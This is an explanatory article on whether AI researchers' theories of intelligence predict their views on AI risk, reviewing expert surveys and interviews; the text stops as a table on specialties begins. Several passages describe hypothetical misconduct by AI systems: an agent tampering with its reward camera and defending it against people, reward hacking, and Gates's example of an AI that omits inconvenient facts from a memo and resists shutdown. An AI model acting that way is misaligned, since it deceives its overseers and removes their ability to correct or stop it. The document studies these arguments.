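# Do researchers' theories of intelligence predict their views on AI risk?

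## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about what intelligence is and about whether highly intelligent machines would endanger humanity. Richard Sutton, a founder of the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards, said in a 2025 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*) that intelligence means altering one's actions to increase reward. He also said that AI or AI-augmented humans will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now, and encouraged people to think positively about that. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, has also defined intelligence in terms of reward. But he and Michael Cohen argued in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation, 2022) that deploying a sufficiently advanced reward-seeking agent would probably be incompatible with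 human survival.

The question of whether researchers' theories of intelligence predict their views on AI risk has two parts. The first is whether people who hold certain beliefs about intelligence also tend to hold certain beliefs about danger. The second is whether the beliefs about intelligence are a good reason for the beliefs about danger. Here, a "theory of intelligence" is a view about what intelligence consists of or what a system needs to be intelligent. A "risk view" is a person's position on how likely an AI catastrophe is, how soon it could happen and how bad it would be.

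### Language models, agents and reward

Much of the current argument concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers first train a language model on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. The model can then plausibly continue almost any text, but it is not yet much use as an assistant, so developers train it further. One important method, according to Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025), is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely.

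Reinforcement learning is older and much broader than that. A program takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and learns which actions bring the most reward. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the set-up with a game played with two 50-cent coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up (none, one or two) and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so a player who always guesses "one" earns 50 cents a round on average, and no other strategy does better. But the player isn't told that the coins are fair. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in 81% of rounds, and a player that keeps count will eventually switch to guessing "two".

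The player in this game is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. More loosely, an agent is any system that chooses actions to pursue goals. A language model becomes an agent in this looser sense when a developer connects it to a web browser or a code editor and gives it a task.

Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. It is hard partly because a reward stands in for what people want and leaves some of it out. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, start from the premise that human preferences are too complex to write down in full, so every AI pursues a somewhat wrong objective. The bad results are usually called reward hacking. They say that most examples in the earlier literature are harmless and that developers can typically fix the objective. The worry is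 about much more capable systems, namely artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which greatly exceeds them in almost all.

### What intelligence might be

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, examines six definitions, including IQ scores, efficiency of learning and the ability to predict, and reports that no definition has won wide agreement. Four ideas matter most for the question of risk, because each seems to bear on what kind of machine could become dangerous, or on whether today's machines are developing into that kind.

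**Intelligence needs a body.** Chen traces this claim to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in 1979 that AI systems cannot have genuine intelligence because intelligence requires embodiment, meaning a body that senses and acts in the physical world. Someone might think a mind needs a body at every moment, or only while it is learning. Chen sets Dreyfus's objection aside by considering AI systems that already have humanlike perception and movement, and asking how intelligent those systems are. Because robots have bodies, a person can accept the theory and still expect intelligent machines, provided someone builds them with sensors and motors.

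**Intelligence is learning from reward.** Sutton defines experience as the continuing stream of an agent's sensations, actions and rewards, and intelligence as changing the actions to get more reward. He thinks knowledge consists of predictions about the stream (if I do this, that will follow), which the agent can check against what happens next. He also thinks intelligence requires goals. He told Patel that a system without goals is just behaving, and that language models have no real goals because predicting the next word does not change the world.

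**Intelligence needs a world model, and language models lack one.** A world model is an internal model that predicts what will happen, including the results of one's own actions. Sutton holds this view too. When Patel suggested that language models have the best world models anyone in AI has made, Sutton disagreed, saying that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. The theory combines a claim about intelligence in general with a claim about one technology, and Patel could accept the first while rejecting the second. Experiments on language models could likewise disprove the second claim without disproving the first.

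**Intelligence is an abstract capacity for reaching goals, on any hardware.** Legg and Hutter define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and they want a definition that favours no particular senses and no particular material, whether silicon or neurons. They make this exact as follows. Let V(π, μ) be the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, on a scale where the total never exceeds 1. The agent's intelligence is then a weighted sum over all computable environments of this kind:

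Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. The formula has no term for a body or for how the agent picks its actions. Two agents that collect the same rewards get the same score, even if one learned everything from scratch and a programmer scripted all of the other's actions.

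These four views overlap. Legg and Hutter represent goals as rewards, a framework they acknowledge borrowing from reinforcement learning. Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, which closely resembles theirs. But Sutton cares that an agent learns to succeed from its own experience, which Legg and Hutter's formula does not require. These views are also matters of degree. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. A yes-or-no question about whether they are intelligent would not capture that estimate.

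Some of the disagreement may be about what "intelligence" means. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a commentary on the two computer scientists' public debate about AI risk, suggests that they used the word differently. Russell seemed to mean the ability to exert flexible influence over the future, and Mitchell seemed to mean something closer to being benevolent or helpful. If that is right, the two could agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent.

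The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) avoided this problem in *The Superintelligent Will* by defining intelligence as, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He then made two claims that recur in much of the literature on AI risk. The orthogonality thesis says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Philosophers dispute the orthogonality thesis, and it would be false by definition if "intelligent" meant what Mitchell appears to mean by it.

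### What a risk view is made of

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A person's view of AI risk has at least three parts: how probable they think such a catastrophe is, how soon it could come, and how they would feel about AI replacing humans as the leading form of intelligence. Any of these can change without the others changing. People often place these views on a single scale from optimist to pessimist, which can hide those differences.

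| | Expects AGI | Chance that AI then displaces humanity | Feeling about that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | in 5 years | 60% | horror |
| Bashir | in 5 years | 1% | horror |
| Clara | in 60 years | 95% | approval |

Bashir and Clara feel good about the future of AI. Anna and Clara think people probably won't still be in charge a century from now. Clara disagrees with the other two about whether AGI is close. No single scale can represent all three people's views. Calling Clara an optimist or a pessimist would leave out the interesting part of her opinion, which is that she is a successionist, someone who thinks it good or acceptable for AI to replace humans.

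It is also unclear how Clara should answer a survey that asks for the probability of an existential catastrophe. Human extinction counts as one under the definition above, however anybody feels about it. But "humanity's prospects" is open to some interpretation, and Sutton told Patel that it is our choice whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as something alien. Someone who regards them as offspring may expect exactly what Anna expects and give a much lower probability.

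Sutton and Hutter differ in a similar way. Sutton thinks it inevitable that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time, though he leaves room for augmented humans and for good outcomes as well as bad ones. Cohen and Hutter expect a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner to compete with people for every joule of usable energy and to win, leaving none for people to live on. In both forecasts power passes to the more intelligent party, and much of the difference between Sutton and Hutter is in how they feel about that.

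Shane Legg, Hutter's co-author and a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, shows how timing can come apart from alarm. In 2023 he told TIME that he still gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, a forecast that had once struck colleagues as crazy. He also gave a 70% chance that he and others would have solved the alignment problem by the same year. (The remaining 30% is not his probability of catastrophe. Developers might hold back an unaligned system, or it might do only limited damage.)

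Objections to worrying about AI are just as mixed. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorts them into six groups. He puts the objection that superintelligence is too far away under priorities, the objection that an AI without a body cannot hurt anyone under technical matters, and "let the smarter beings win" under ethics. Three people could each hold one of these objections and have almost nothing in common except that they aren't worried. A longer catalogue by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, adds people who reason from ignorance, such as the computer scientist Michael Littman. He considers it futile to study the safety of AGI seriously before anyone understands AGI, and compares it to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. This is advice about what to work on now, and it is compatible with any probability of catastrophe. Both catalogues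 present scepticism as a mistake to be corrected, so they are better guides to the variety of the objections than to their merits. "Risk sceptic" therefore covers both anyone who thinks an AI-caused existential catastrophe very unlikely and anyone who thinks it not worth attention now.

### Correlation, cause and reason

The word "predict" can mean three things in the question, and they need different evidence.

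"Predict" can mean that the beliefs are correlated, so that knowing a researcher's theory of intelligence helps you guess their view of AI risk. Testing this requires asking the same people about both, and those people must be a fair sample of a definite group. In a made-up example, 20 of 100 researchers who think intelligence needs a body are seriously worried about AI, compared with 40 of 100 who think it doesn't. The theory predicts worry in this sense, but the figures don't show why the two are correlated.

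"Predict" can also mean that one belief causes the other. A single survey can't show this, because something else might produce both beliefs. Robotics, for example, might attract people who think intelligence requires a body and, for unrelated reasons, people who are hard to alarm. Employers might matter too, since Yampolskiy lists funding, careers and stock options among the sources of scepticism. Views on risk could also influence theories of intelligence, if people who dislike a frightening conclusion look for a theory that rules it out. Following researchers over time to see which belief changes first would provide better evidence. The best evidence would come from an experiment in which a random half of the researchers received a persuasive case for one theory, followed by a check on whether their estimates of risk shifted.

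The remaining meaning is logical support, where the risk view would be more credible if the theory were true. Polls can't establish this, so one has to lay out the argument and look for premises that the theory doesn't supply. Cohen and Hutter's argument is a good example. They imagine a box that displays a number for how good the world is, and an agent that sees the number through a camera and gets it as its reward. The agent can't tell at first whether its reward follows the number on the box or the number the camera sees, so it tests this, for instance by putting a piece of paper with a different number between them. It finds that the reward follows the camera, and from then on it works to permanently secure the camera's view against every possible disturbance, including people.

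Reward-seeking is one premise of this argument. Others are that the agent will run the experiment, can gain that much power, and would beat humans in a contest. The academic paper behind the article, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), also discusses designs meant to avoid the problem, such as agents that look only a short way ahead or that imitate people, and raises concerns about each. The argument of Marklund and colleagues has a similar structure. They prove that under certain conditions a fixed objective leads to catastrophe once capabilities are advanced enough, and also that constraining capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results. A reader can therefore believe that intelligence is all about reward without accepting the conclusion of either argument.

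Logical support and correlation can occur separately. A theory might give an excellent reason for a conclusion that hardly any of its adherents have drawn, or nearly all of its adherents might share a conclusion that doesn't follow from it.

Much of the public discussion of this question relies on lists of famous names. Such examples can disprove a claim about everyone who holds a theory, but they cannot show how common a view is among those who do. Sutton and Hutter both tie intelligence to reward, yet Sutton does not see its arrival in machines as a disaster and Hutter is not relaxed about it. Researchers who hold this theory therefore do not all share one view of the risk. Now suppose 1,000 researchers hold the reward theory and 900 of them are unworried. A journalist who quotes the five most outspoken people on each side will leave readers with the impression of an even split.

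The people who get quoted are unlikely to be typical, either. Patel introduced the subject of succession by telling Sutton that his perspective was quite different from that of many other guests, and interviewing people for that reason doesn't produce a representative sample. The people quoted are also not independent of one another. Axios reports that Andrew Barto, who shared the Turing Award with Sutton, also thinks current fears about AI are overblown, but Sutton was once Barto's student, just as Legg was once Hutter's. Even a much longer list wouldn't give a rate unless we knew how many researchers hold the same theory and have never been asked about the danger.

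## Surveys that asked about both intelligence and danger

Surveys have asked the same AI researchers about both intelligence and danger for more than fifty years, but a link between their views would show up only if someone compared each person's answers. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists what brain studies might contribute to machine intelligence and how great the risk was that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes his results. About half of those who answered the takeover question called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie's account is very short, and Müller and Bostrom mention no comparison of the two sets of answers. Later researchers have mostly left out that comparison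 too.

### Bodies, brains and forecasts

Müller and Bostrom's survey is the main exception. In 2012 and 2013 they invited about 550 people from four groups to fill in a short online questionnaire, and 170 (31%) replied. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Before asking when such a machine would exist, they asked which research approaches might contribute the most to building one. Respondents could choose any number of 17 options, and 34.9% chose "embodied systems".

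The two philosophers asked this question first partly to find out whether people who favoured a particular approach would make different forecasts. Their example was whether people who think embodied systems are crucial would expect a longer wait. They found no relevant correlation between the boxes people ticked and their later predictions. Those predictions included the long-run effect on humanity, for which respondents divided 100% among five outcomes ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The finding therefore seems to cover danger as well as timing, although timing is the only example they give.

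This is the most direct test of the link in any of these surveys, and the result was negative. But ticking a box is a weak sign of holding a theory. The percentages for the 17 boxes add up to more than 470, so the average respondent ticked nearly five. Someone could tick "embodied systems" alongside "faster computing hardware" and "large-scale datasets" without believing that a machine must have a body to be intelligent. Only 4.1% ticked "robotics", so at least seven in eight of those who ticked "embodied systems" did not tick "robotics". Perhaps they had simulated bodies in mind, or a style of research.

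The size of the sample matters as well. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 (people high on one thing are always low on the other) through 0 (no tendency either way) to 1. With 170 respondents, a coefficient has to reach about 0.15 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A strong link between embodiment and forecasts would almost certainly have shown up. A weak one might not have, and Müller and Bostrom publish neither the coefficients nor the size at which they would have called one relevant. (They did put the raw data online.)

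Hubert Dreyfus, who held that intelligence requires a body, refused to take part in the survey. He had been a keynote speaker at a conference whose participants made up one of the four groups surveyed. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, adding that talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided. If the people most committed to embodiment were also the most likely to refuse, the remaining supporters of that view would hold it less strongly, and any correlation would look smaller than it is. Müller and Bostrom worried about this sort of bias and pressed 28 randomly chosen people who hadn't replied to do so. Three did, which is too few to show whether the results were biased.

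An earlier poll included a more direct question about bodies. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports the views of 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for researchers trying to build general intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), the questionnaire included questions about whether the first AGIs would have a physical body, a virtual one or hardly any, and which technical approach they would use. Respondents also estimated the probability of a bad outcome for humanity if the first AGI to pass the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass as human) came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company.

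*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine summary of the results, reports that a few respondents were very optimistic about robotics as the way to AGI, while the rest thought robotics probably unnecessary. Four people put the chance of a bad outcome above 60% whoever built the machine. Neither the magazine summary nor AI Impacts' account breaks down the answers about danger by the answers about bodies or technical approach, so they don't show whether any of those four were among the robotics enthusiasts.

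With only 21 people, such a table would have been weak evidence. Suppose three of them favoured robotics, and that this had nothing to do with how worried they were. The chance that none of the three would be among the four most worried people is (17 × 16 × 15) / (21 × 20 × 19), or 51%. A reader might well mistake that chance result for evidence that roboticists don't worry.

In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) compared the answers to their survey questions pair by pair. They collected 35 questionnaires at a January 2011 conference on machine intelligence, a response rate of about 41%. They asked how much the first human-level machine would resemble a human brain. Eight people expected a design extremely close to biology, such as a brain copied into software, 12 expected one substantially inspired by biology, and 12 expected one that was completely artificial, related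 to the brain as an aeroplane is to a bird. They also asked how good or bad the consequences would be.

Among about 120 pairs of answers, around six would look significant by chance, so Sandberg and Bostrom used a stricter threshold for significance. Three correlations passed. In one, people who gave a later date for a 10% chance of human-level AI were more likely to predict neutral consequences. None of the three involved resemblance to the brain, but with only 35 respondents, a coefficient had to be above roughly 0.56 to pass, and correlations that large between opinions are rare. The question about brains also asked for a forecast, so someone who thinks intelligence could run on any hardware might still have predicted that copying a brain will work first.

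### What people thought language models could do

These early polls came before language models mattered much. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) has much better data on the theory that such models lack something essential to intelligence. NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of AI that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, 480 people completed the survey. The analysis covers the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers for the field's main association in the previous three years, about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified. Respondents could agree or disagree with each statement, strongly or weakly, or decline to take a side, but there was no neutral option.

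A bare majority of respondents, 51%, agreed that some model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power. They could agree with this without thinking that the models of 2022 understood anything. Agreement rose to 67% when the hypothetical model could also learn from images or from sensor and motor data. Some respondents evidently thought that contact with the world beyond text makes a difference, a view related to, but weaker than, the claim that intelligence needs a body.

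Far fewer, 17%, agreed that scaling up existing techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would practically solve any important problem in NLP. Thirty-six percent agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Because the statement said only "plausible", a person who puts the chance at 2% and a person who puts it at 50% could both agree. Some respondents commented that they would have agreed if the comparison had been milder than nuclear war, and others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions at all.

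These percentages are enough to rule out a simple story in which the people who fear AI are the people who think scaling will do everything. Even if every one of the 17% also accepted the catastrophe statement, they would make up less than half of the 36% who accepted it. The rest must have thought a catastrophe plausible without agreeing that existing techniques were enough. (The figures leave out people who took no side, so this arithmetic is approximate.)

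Believers in language models may still have been more likely than doubters to accept the catastrophe statement. Michael and colleagues calculated correlations between every pair of statements. People who thought a text-only model could understand language were also more likely to see recent work as a significant step towards AGI (0.42) and to think that scaling would be enough (0.30). They were less likely to think that solving some important problems would require representations based on linguistic theory (−0.38). There were thus recognisable optimistic and pessimistic positions on language models, though Michael and colleagues stress that individuals don't divide neatly between them.

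The catastrophe statement is missing from this pattern. It isn't involved in any of the 20 strongest correlations that Michael and colleagues list between statements from different parts of the questionnaire. The weakest coefficient on that list is 0.28, so any correlation between accepting the catastrophe statement and believing in understanding, or in scaling, must lie between −0.28 and 0.28. At either extreme, one answer would account for about 8% of the variation in the other.

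It is tempting to build the missing link in two steps. Belief in understanding went with belief in progress towards AGI, and belief in progress towards AGI went with acceptance of the catastrophe statement, since all the statements in that part of the questionnaire correlated positively. But correlations can't be chained together like this unless they are very strong. Suppose A and B correlate at 0.42, and B and C at 0.3 (a made-up figure). Then the correlation between A and C can lie anywhere within

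r(AB) · r(BC) ± √[(1 − r(AB)²)(1 − r(BC)²)] = 0.126 ± 0.866

which runs from −0.74 to 0.99. In other words, the two known correlations leave almost every possibility open.

Michael and colleagues also used principal component analysis to look for bundles of opinions that vary together. The largest bundle, which they named "Scaling Maximalism", combines the belief that models can understand language with approval of scaling. The catastrophe statement isn't among its five leading opinions. It appears in a smaller bundle, "Deep Learning Pessimism", with the views that research on explaining AI models is on the wrong track, that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value, and that the field won't do good in future. This is roughly the reverse of what you would expect if doubting the science made people less worried about the danger. It suggests that researchers can think poorly of the field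 and also fear catastrophe, but the evidence is weak because this bundle accounts for only 5.2% of the variation in the answers.

About 23% of respondents accepted the catastrophe statement and also agreed that NLP would have a good overall effect on the world, so accepting the statement did not always mean pessimism about the field. Respondents gave these opinions months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the "existing techniques" they judged were those of 2022.

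### Why groups are a poor substitute for theories

When nobody has compared the answers person by person, the next best option seems to be comparing groups whose members probably hold different theories. Müller and Bostrom's four groups look promising for this. The PT-AI group had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and many of them were critical of claims that progress would be easy. The AGI group had attended conferences on general intelligence in Oxford in December 2012, and most did technical work. The EETN group were members of the Greek AI association. The TOP100 group were the 100 most-cited living AI authors, who tended to be senior.

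| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Mean probability of existential catastrophe, if such machines exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |

The people at the AGI conferences gave existential catastrophe three times the probability that the most-cited authors (the TOP100) gave it. They also gave 28% to an "extremely good" outcome, so they expected high stakes more than they expected disaster. It is doubtful that their theory of intelligence led them to these views, because the four groups surveyed chose much the same research approaches. The only significant difference concerned whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), which 46% of the AGI group chose and none of the TOP100 did.

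The philosophers who doubted easy progress and the enthusiasts working towards AGI both gave much higher estimates of the probability of catastrophe than the two groups of mainstream researchers. Müller and Bostrom describe the philosophers and enthusiasts as having different theoretical backgrounds, but the estimates from these two groups were only six percentage points apart.

There are several other possible explanations for the differences. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that supplied the PT-AI and AGI groups, and one of the Oxford events was about the impacts and risks of AGI. People who are worried about AI are presumably more likely to attend a conference about its risks, and then to answer a questionnaire from its organisers. Response rates ranged from 10% among the Greek researchers to 65% in the AGI group. The groups also differed in age, country and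 how much technical work their members did. The catastrophe figures are means, so a few high answers can raise them considerably. In a group of 29, three people who answer 80% will produce a mean of 8% even if everyone else answers zero.

In Michael and colleagues' survey, 37% of women agreed that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 58% of men. Yet 46% of women accepted the catastrophe statement, compared with 36% of respondents overall. These group averages are the opposite of what we would expect if doubts about language models made people less worried.

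The survey also doesn't show that doubting language models makes people more worried. The percentages establish only that at least about 9% of women both doubted that such models could understand language and thought a catastrophe plausible. Even more respondents who considered themselves part of an under-represented minority, 53%, thought a catastrophe plausible. Michael and colleagues suggest that people from groups that technology has already harmed may be more pessimistic about society's ability to manage dangerous technology, an explanation that doesn't involve theories of intelligence.

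*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) appears to have the group comparison that the other surveys lack. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses (about 10%). Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was about whether existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, defined here as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Another was that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

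| Mean agreement, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The more a group believed in existing methods, the less it thought the risks were overstated, with no exceptions. This is what we would expect if doubts about current AI were a major reason people worry less about its dangers.

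But with three groups, chance alone would produce a perfect reversal of the ranking one time in six. The gap between academics and industry on existing paradigms is 0.11 of a point, which is negligible with fewer than twenty people in the industry group. The reversal therefore depends on the safety researchers, who were 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people. Their averages may come from only seven. All nine of the group's published averages are multiples of one-seventh (3.57 is 25/7 and 1.57 is 11/7), and among groups of ten or fewer, only a group of seven could produce them. In a group of seven, one person switching from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" would move the average by 0.57.

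Most of these few people came from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, where Field was also working. People generally join an AI safety fellowship because they already take the risk seriously. They may well believe that existing methods will lead to AGI, and that belief may be why they became worried. Or they may have picked up both opinions from the same colleagues. Comparing group averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

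### The tool and the agent

Field's main result comes from comparing answers across the whole sample, which avoids some of these problems. The statements fall into two sets, and people who agreed with one statement in a set tended to agree with the others. The "controllable tool" set contains the views that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives, that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. The "uncontrollable agent" set contains the views that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People with the tool view tended to want AGI sooner.

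Field concludes that some disagreements about safety stem from deeper differences in how experts conceive of AI. If that is right, theories of intelligence and views on risk probably go together, so it matters what the statements mean.

Several of these statements are nearly claims about risk themselves. Someone who believes that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI has in effect decided that a runaway AI won't destroy us, so we should expect that person to tend to think the risks are overstated. The correlation is real, but it tells us little about what respondents think intelligence is.

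Such overlap is likely because of how Field wrote the statements. Field used a language model to extract AI researchers' objections and counterarguments from the transcripts of 42 interviews in which Vael Gates had presented them with arguments for existential risk. Field then rewrote the nine leading ones as statements to rate. The statements therefore came from arguments about risk, and nobody selected them to find out what respondents think intelligence is.

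The statement about tools without goals is the most interesting of the set because agreeing with it can reflect a theory of intelligence. A person might think that intelligence is separate from having goals, so a system could become brilliant without wanting anything. One respondent wrote almost exactly this, saying that intelligence and autonomy are independent and that current language models have no motives of their own. That respondent's view of risk follows from their theory. But others might agree with the same statement because they expect companies to build only obedient products, or because they can't imagine a computer program wanting something, and the numbers alone don't distinguish between these reasons.

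The statement about existing paradigms is a cleaner measure, since a person can think that current methods will produce AGI and be optimistic, afraid or indifferent about it. Field's diagram of the strongest correlations links two statements only if their coefficient is at least 0.25, and this statement doesn't appear in it. The connection seen in the group averages therefore does not stand out among individuals. The sample may have been too small to show it, as only 87 of the 111 people reached the final third of the questionnaire.

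Some respondents connected intelligence and danger themselves. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one person answered that the current approach does not lead to general AI. Another said it was the belief that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models. So at least one researcher thought that doubts about current methods weaken the case for worry, and at least one other had noticed that they might not. These comments are too few to show how common either view is.

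The measure of risk views is also imprecise. In the whole sample, 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3%, and keeps hearing 50%, could think the danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to work on it. A correlation with thinking the risks are overstated is therefore not quite the same as a correlation with thinking they are small.

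According to the detailed results of Field's survey, 21% of experts said they knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Others had heard of it but knew less about it, so the abstract's statement that only 21% had heard of it is incorrect.

### Expecting general intelligence

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is by far the largest of these surveys. The researchers invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, had a response rate of 7.6% and analysed 4,260 responses. The paper appeared in March 2026, but the answers date from June and July 2024. Respondents described in their own words what worried them most about AI, and the researchers sorted the replies into categories. The survey also asked whether AGI is inevitable, without defining AGI; 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side.

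Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. These differences are statistically solid and unsurprising, since people who think nobody will ever build AGI have little reason to fear it and are easily irritated by those who keep promising it.

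However, people with quite different ideas of intelligence can agree on whether AGI is inevitable. A researcher who expects AGI to be a robot and one who expects it to be a program in a data centre would both count as believers here. At most, the result supports one step in the argument that if a theory of intelligence makes someone doubt that AGI will come, that doubt may make existential risk a less pressing worry.

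O'Donovan and colleagues found that people who thought AGI inevitable were more fearful of catastrophe, but also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, though the fear and the enthusiasm may have come from different people. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to name privacy as their main worry (5% against 2%), and it isn't obvious why a belief in AGI should have that effect.

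Only 3% of all respondents named existential risk as their single greatest worry, but this doesn't show that the rest were sceptical of it. Someone can think that AI has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. Field notes that in an earlier survey of thousands of AI authors, roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this sensitivity to question wording among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that optimists about the field are more likely to take part.

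Other recent surveys cover parts of the question. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 475 people whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Luye Bao and colleagues sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI, and looked for links with political ideology, deference to scientific authority, and news habits. The Pew Research Center asked 1,013 experts about AI's effects on society and how governments should regulate it. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise all three surveys, but their summaries don't compare people's views on what intelligence requires with how likely they think a catastrophe is.

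Apart from Müller and Bostrom's brief report of no relevant correlation, there is no direct published test in these surveys of whether people who think intelligence needs a body are less worried about AI. There is also no test of whether the view that intelligence is learning from reward is related to worry about AI, because none of the surveys asked about that view. In a sample of 4,260, a correlation as small as 0.03 would be distinguishable from chance, so adding one question about what intelligence requires and one about the probability of catastrophe would have been enough to detect even a very weak link among the people who replied.

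## Whether a researcher's specialty predicts agreement with risk arguments

Surveys rarely ask researchers what intelligence is, but we might be able to infer their theories from their specialties. For example, reinforcement learning researchers design agents to maximize reward, and roboticists build bodies.

Specialty is only a rough guide to a researcher's views. An engineer can use reinforcement learning to make a chatbot more polite without believing that intelligence is learning from reward. A roboticist can think that a program in a data centre could be as intelligent as any person, and still prefer to build machines that fold laundry. People in the same specialty also disagree. In Michael and colleagues' survey of language researchers, 57% agreed that recent research had brought AGI significantly closer, which is not far from an even split.

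Comparing specialties can understate the effect of theory, because researchers in the same specialty may hold different theories. As a made-up example, suppose 60% of reinforcement learning researchers hold the reward theory, compared with 20% of other AI researchers, and that holding it makes a person 30 percentage points more likely to accept an argument that AI is dangerous. The gap in acceptance between the two groups would then be only (0.60 − 0.20) × 30 = 12 percentage points.

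### Ninety-seven interviews

Most of the evidence on specialties comes from Vael Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, the source of Field's statements about tools and agents. Gates picked 92 of them at random from 2021 submissions to two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and found the other five through recommendations. Most were men, the median age was about 30, and 38 were doctoral students.

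The conversations lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked whether and when AI systems would be general enough to replace people in all current jobs, and then presented two arguments about such systems.

The alignment argument involved an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Wishes like these are hard to translate into mathematics that a machine can optimise. The argument's conclusion is that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

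In the instrumental argument, a version of instrumental convergence, the same AI notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. If it needs approval from a manager who wants a one-page memo, it can leave out the inconvenient facts. The conclusion is that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off or limiting them, and that this too is dangerous.

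Gates and a colleague then read the transcripts and tagged the answers. For the comparison between specialties, anyone who called an argument valid at any point counted as accepting it, even if they also called it invalid. Anyone else who answered counted as rejecting it. By this rule, 55 people accepted the alignment argument and 40 rejected it, while 55 accepted the instrumental argument and 36 rejected it.

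The rule makes a big difference. If all 58 people who called the alignment argument invalid at some point in the conversation had counted as rejecting it, the share of rejections would have been 61% instead of 42%. Many interviewees evidently said things on both sides during conversations that lasted most of an hour.

A researcher can also accept a risk argument without being worried about risk. For example, they might agree that a highly intelligent system would resist being switched off but think that nobody will build one for 300 years.

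The table gives the share of people in each of five specialties who rejected each argument. The specialties come from people's Google Scholar profiles and websites. Computer vision is the branch of AI that interprets images, and deep learning uses neural networks with many layers.

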